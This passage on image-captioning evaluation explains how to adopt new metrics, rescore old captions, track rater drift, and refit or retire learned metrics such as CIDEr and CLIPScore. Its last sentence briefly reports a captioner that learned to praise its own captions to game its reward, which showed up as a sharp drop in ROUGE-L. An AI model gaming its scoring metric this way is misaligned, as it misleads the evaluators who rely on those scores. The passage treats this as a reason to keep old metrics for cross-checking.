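In 2025, the organisers of WMT's general task used automatic scores to choose which systems people would evaluate, so a system that the metrics underrated could miss the human evaluation. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that WMT would drop this selection in 2026 and have people evaluate every system.

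### Changing metrics without losing old results

Evaluators who adopt a new metric can rescore old captions with it to compare them with new ones. This requires the captions, the images and any references, so it is impossible when a paper publishes only its scores.

Converting the old scores with a formula is less reliable because the difference between two metrics' scores can vary from system to system, as the difference between XCOMET's scores and human ratings did in translation.

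Small differences in text format can also affect the scores. The THumB team found that captioning systems differed in their use of capital letters and in how they separated words from punctuation. Before scoring, it removed unnecessary spaces, started each caption with a capital letter and added any missing full stop. A team that re-scores old captions should apply the same formatting rules to all of them and record those rules with the metric's version.

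Re-scoring captions with a new metric can change old conclusions. For example, switching from CIDEr to CLIPScore changes the ranking of THumB's human captions, and human ratings confirm CLIPScore's ranking. If the old and new metrics disagree about a published result and no human ratings exist, having people rate a sample of the saved captions is safer than assuming the newer metric is correct.

The new metric must also work on the old captions. A metric tested only on long, accurate descriptions may not correctly rank the short, often wrong captions of 2015. Evaluators can check this on datasets such as Composite, whose captions come from that period.

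Human ratings also need a link between years, since a new group of raters may be stricter than the last. Evaluators can detect such a shift by including some of the same old captions in every round. If the old captions' average rating falls from 4.0 to 3.7, the new raters are probably stricter, and a new system scoring about 0.3 below an earlier system's past rating wouldn't show that the new one is worse.

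### Refitting or retiring a metric

Developers can sometimes repair a learned metric by training it on ratings of newer captions. The metric may not need a large neural network, since Zhang and colleagues' linear model did at least as well as Polos, DENEB and Pearl on the three newer test sets. A team could refit such a model after each round of ratings, holding out some images for the next test. Teams that train on the existing sets can remove duplicated captions using lists that Zhang and colleagues have published.

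Refitting a metric to new ratings can't supply information that the metric lacks. Ordinary CLIPScore still couldn't evaluate the second half of a long description when its text encoder cuts that half off, and a metric that uses only short references still couldn't identify correct details that the references leave out.

In these cases, evaluators should stop using the metric to choose between systems, train captioners or support claims of progress on the kinds of captions it can't score reliably. They should also say which captions this decision covers. For example, CIDEr fails on CapArena's long descriptions, but evaluators can still use it to compare two versions of a captioner that writes short COCO captions if a recent test supports that use.

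A retired metric can stay in results tables for a while, clearly marked as retired, so that readers can compare new results with older papers. WMT still runs BLEU every year as a baseline, which takes little effort and shows whether newer metrics remain better. An old metric may also reveal a failure that the new one misses, as when ROUGE-L fell sharply after Huang and colleagues' captioner learned to praise its own captions.
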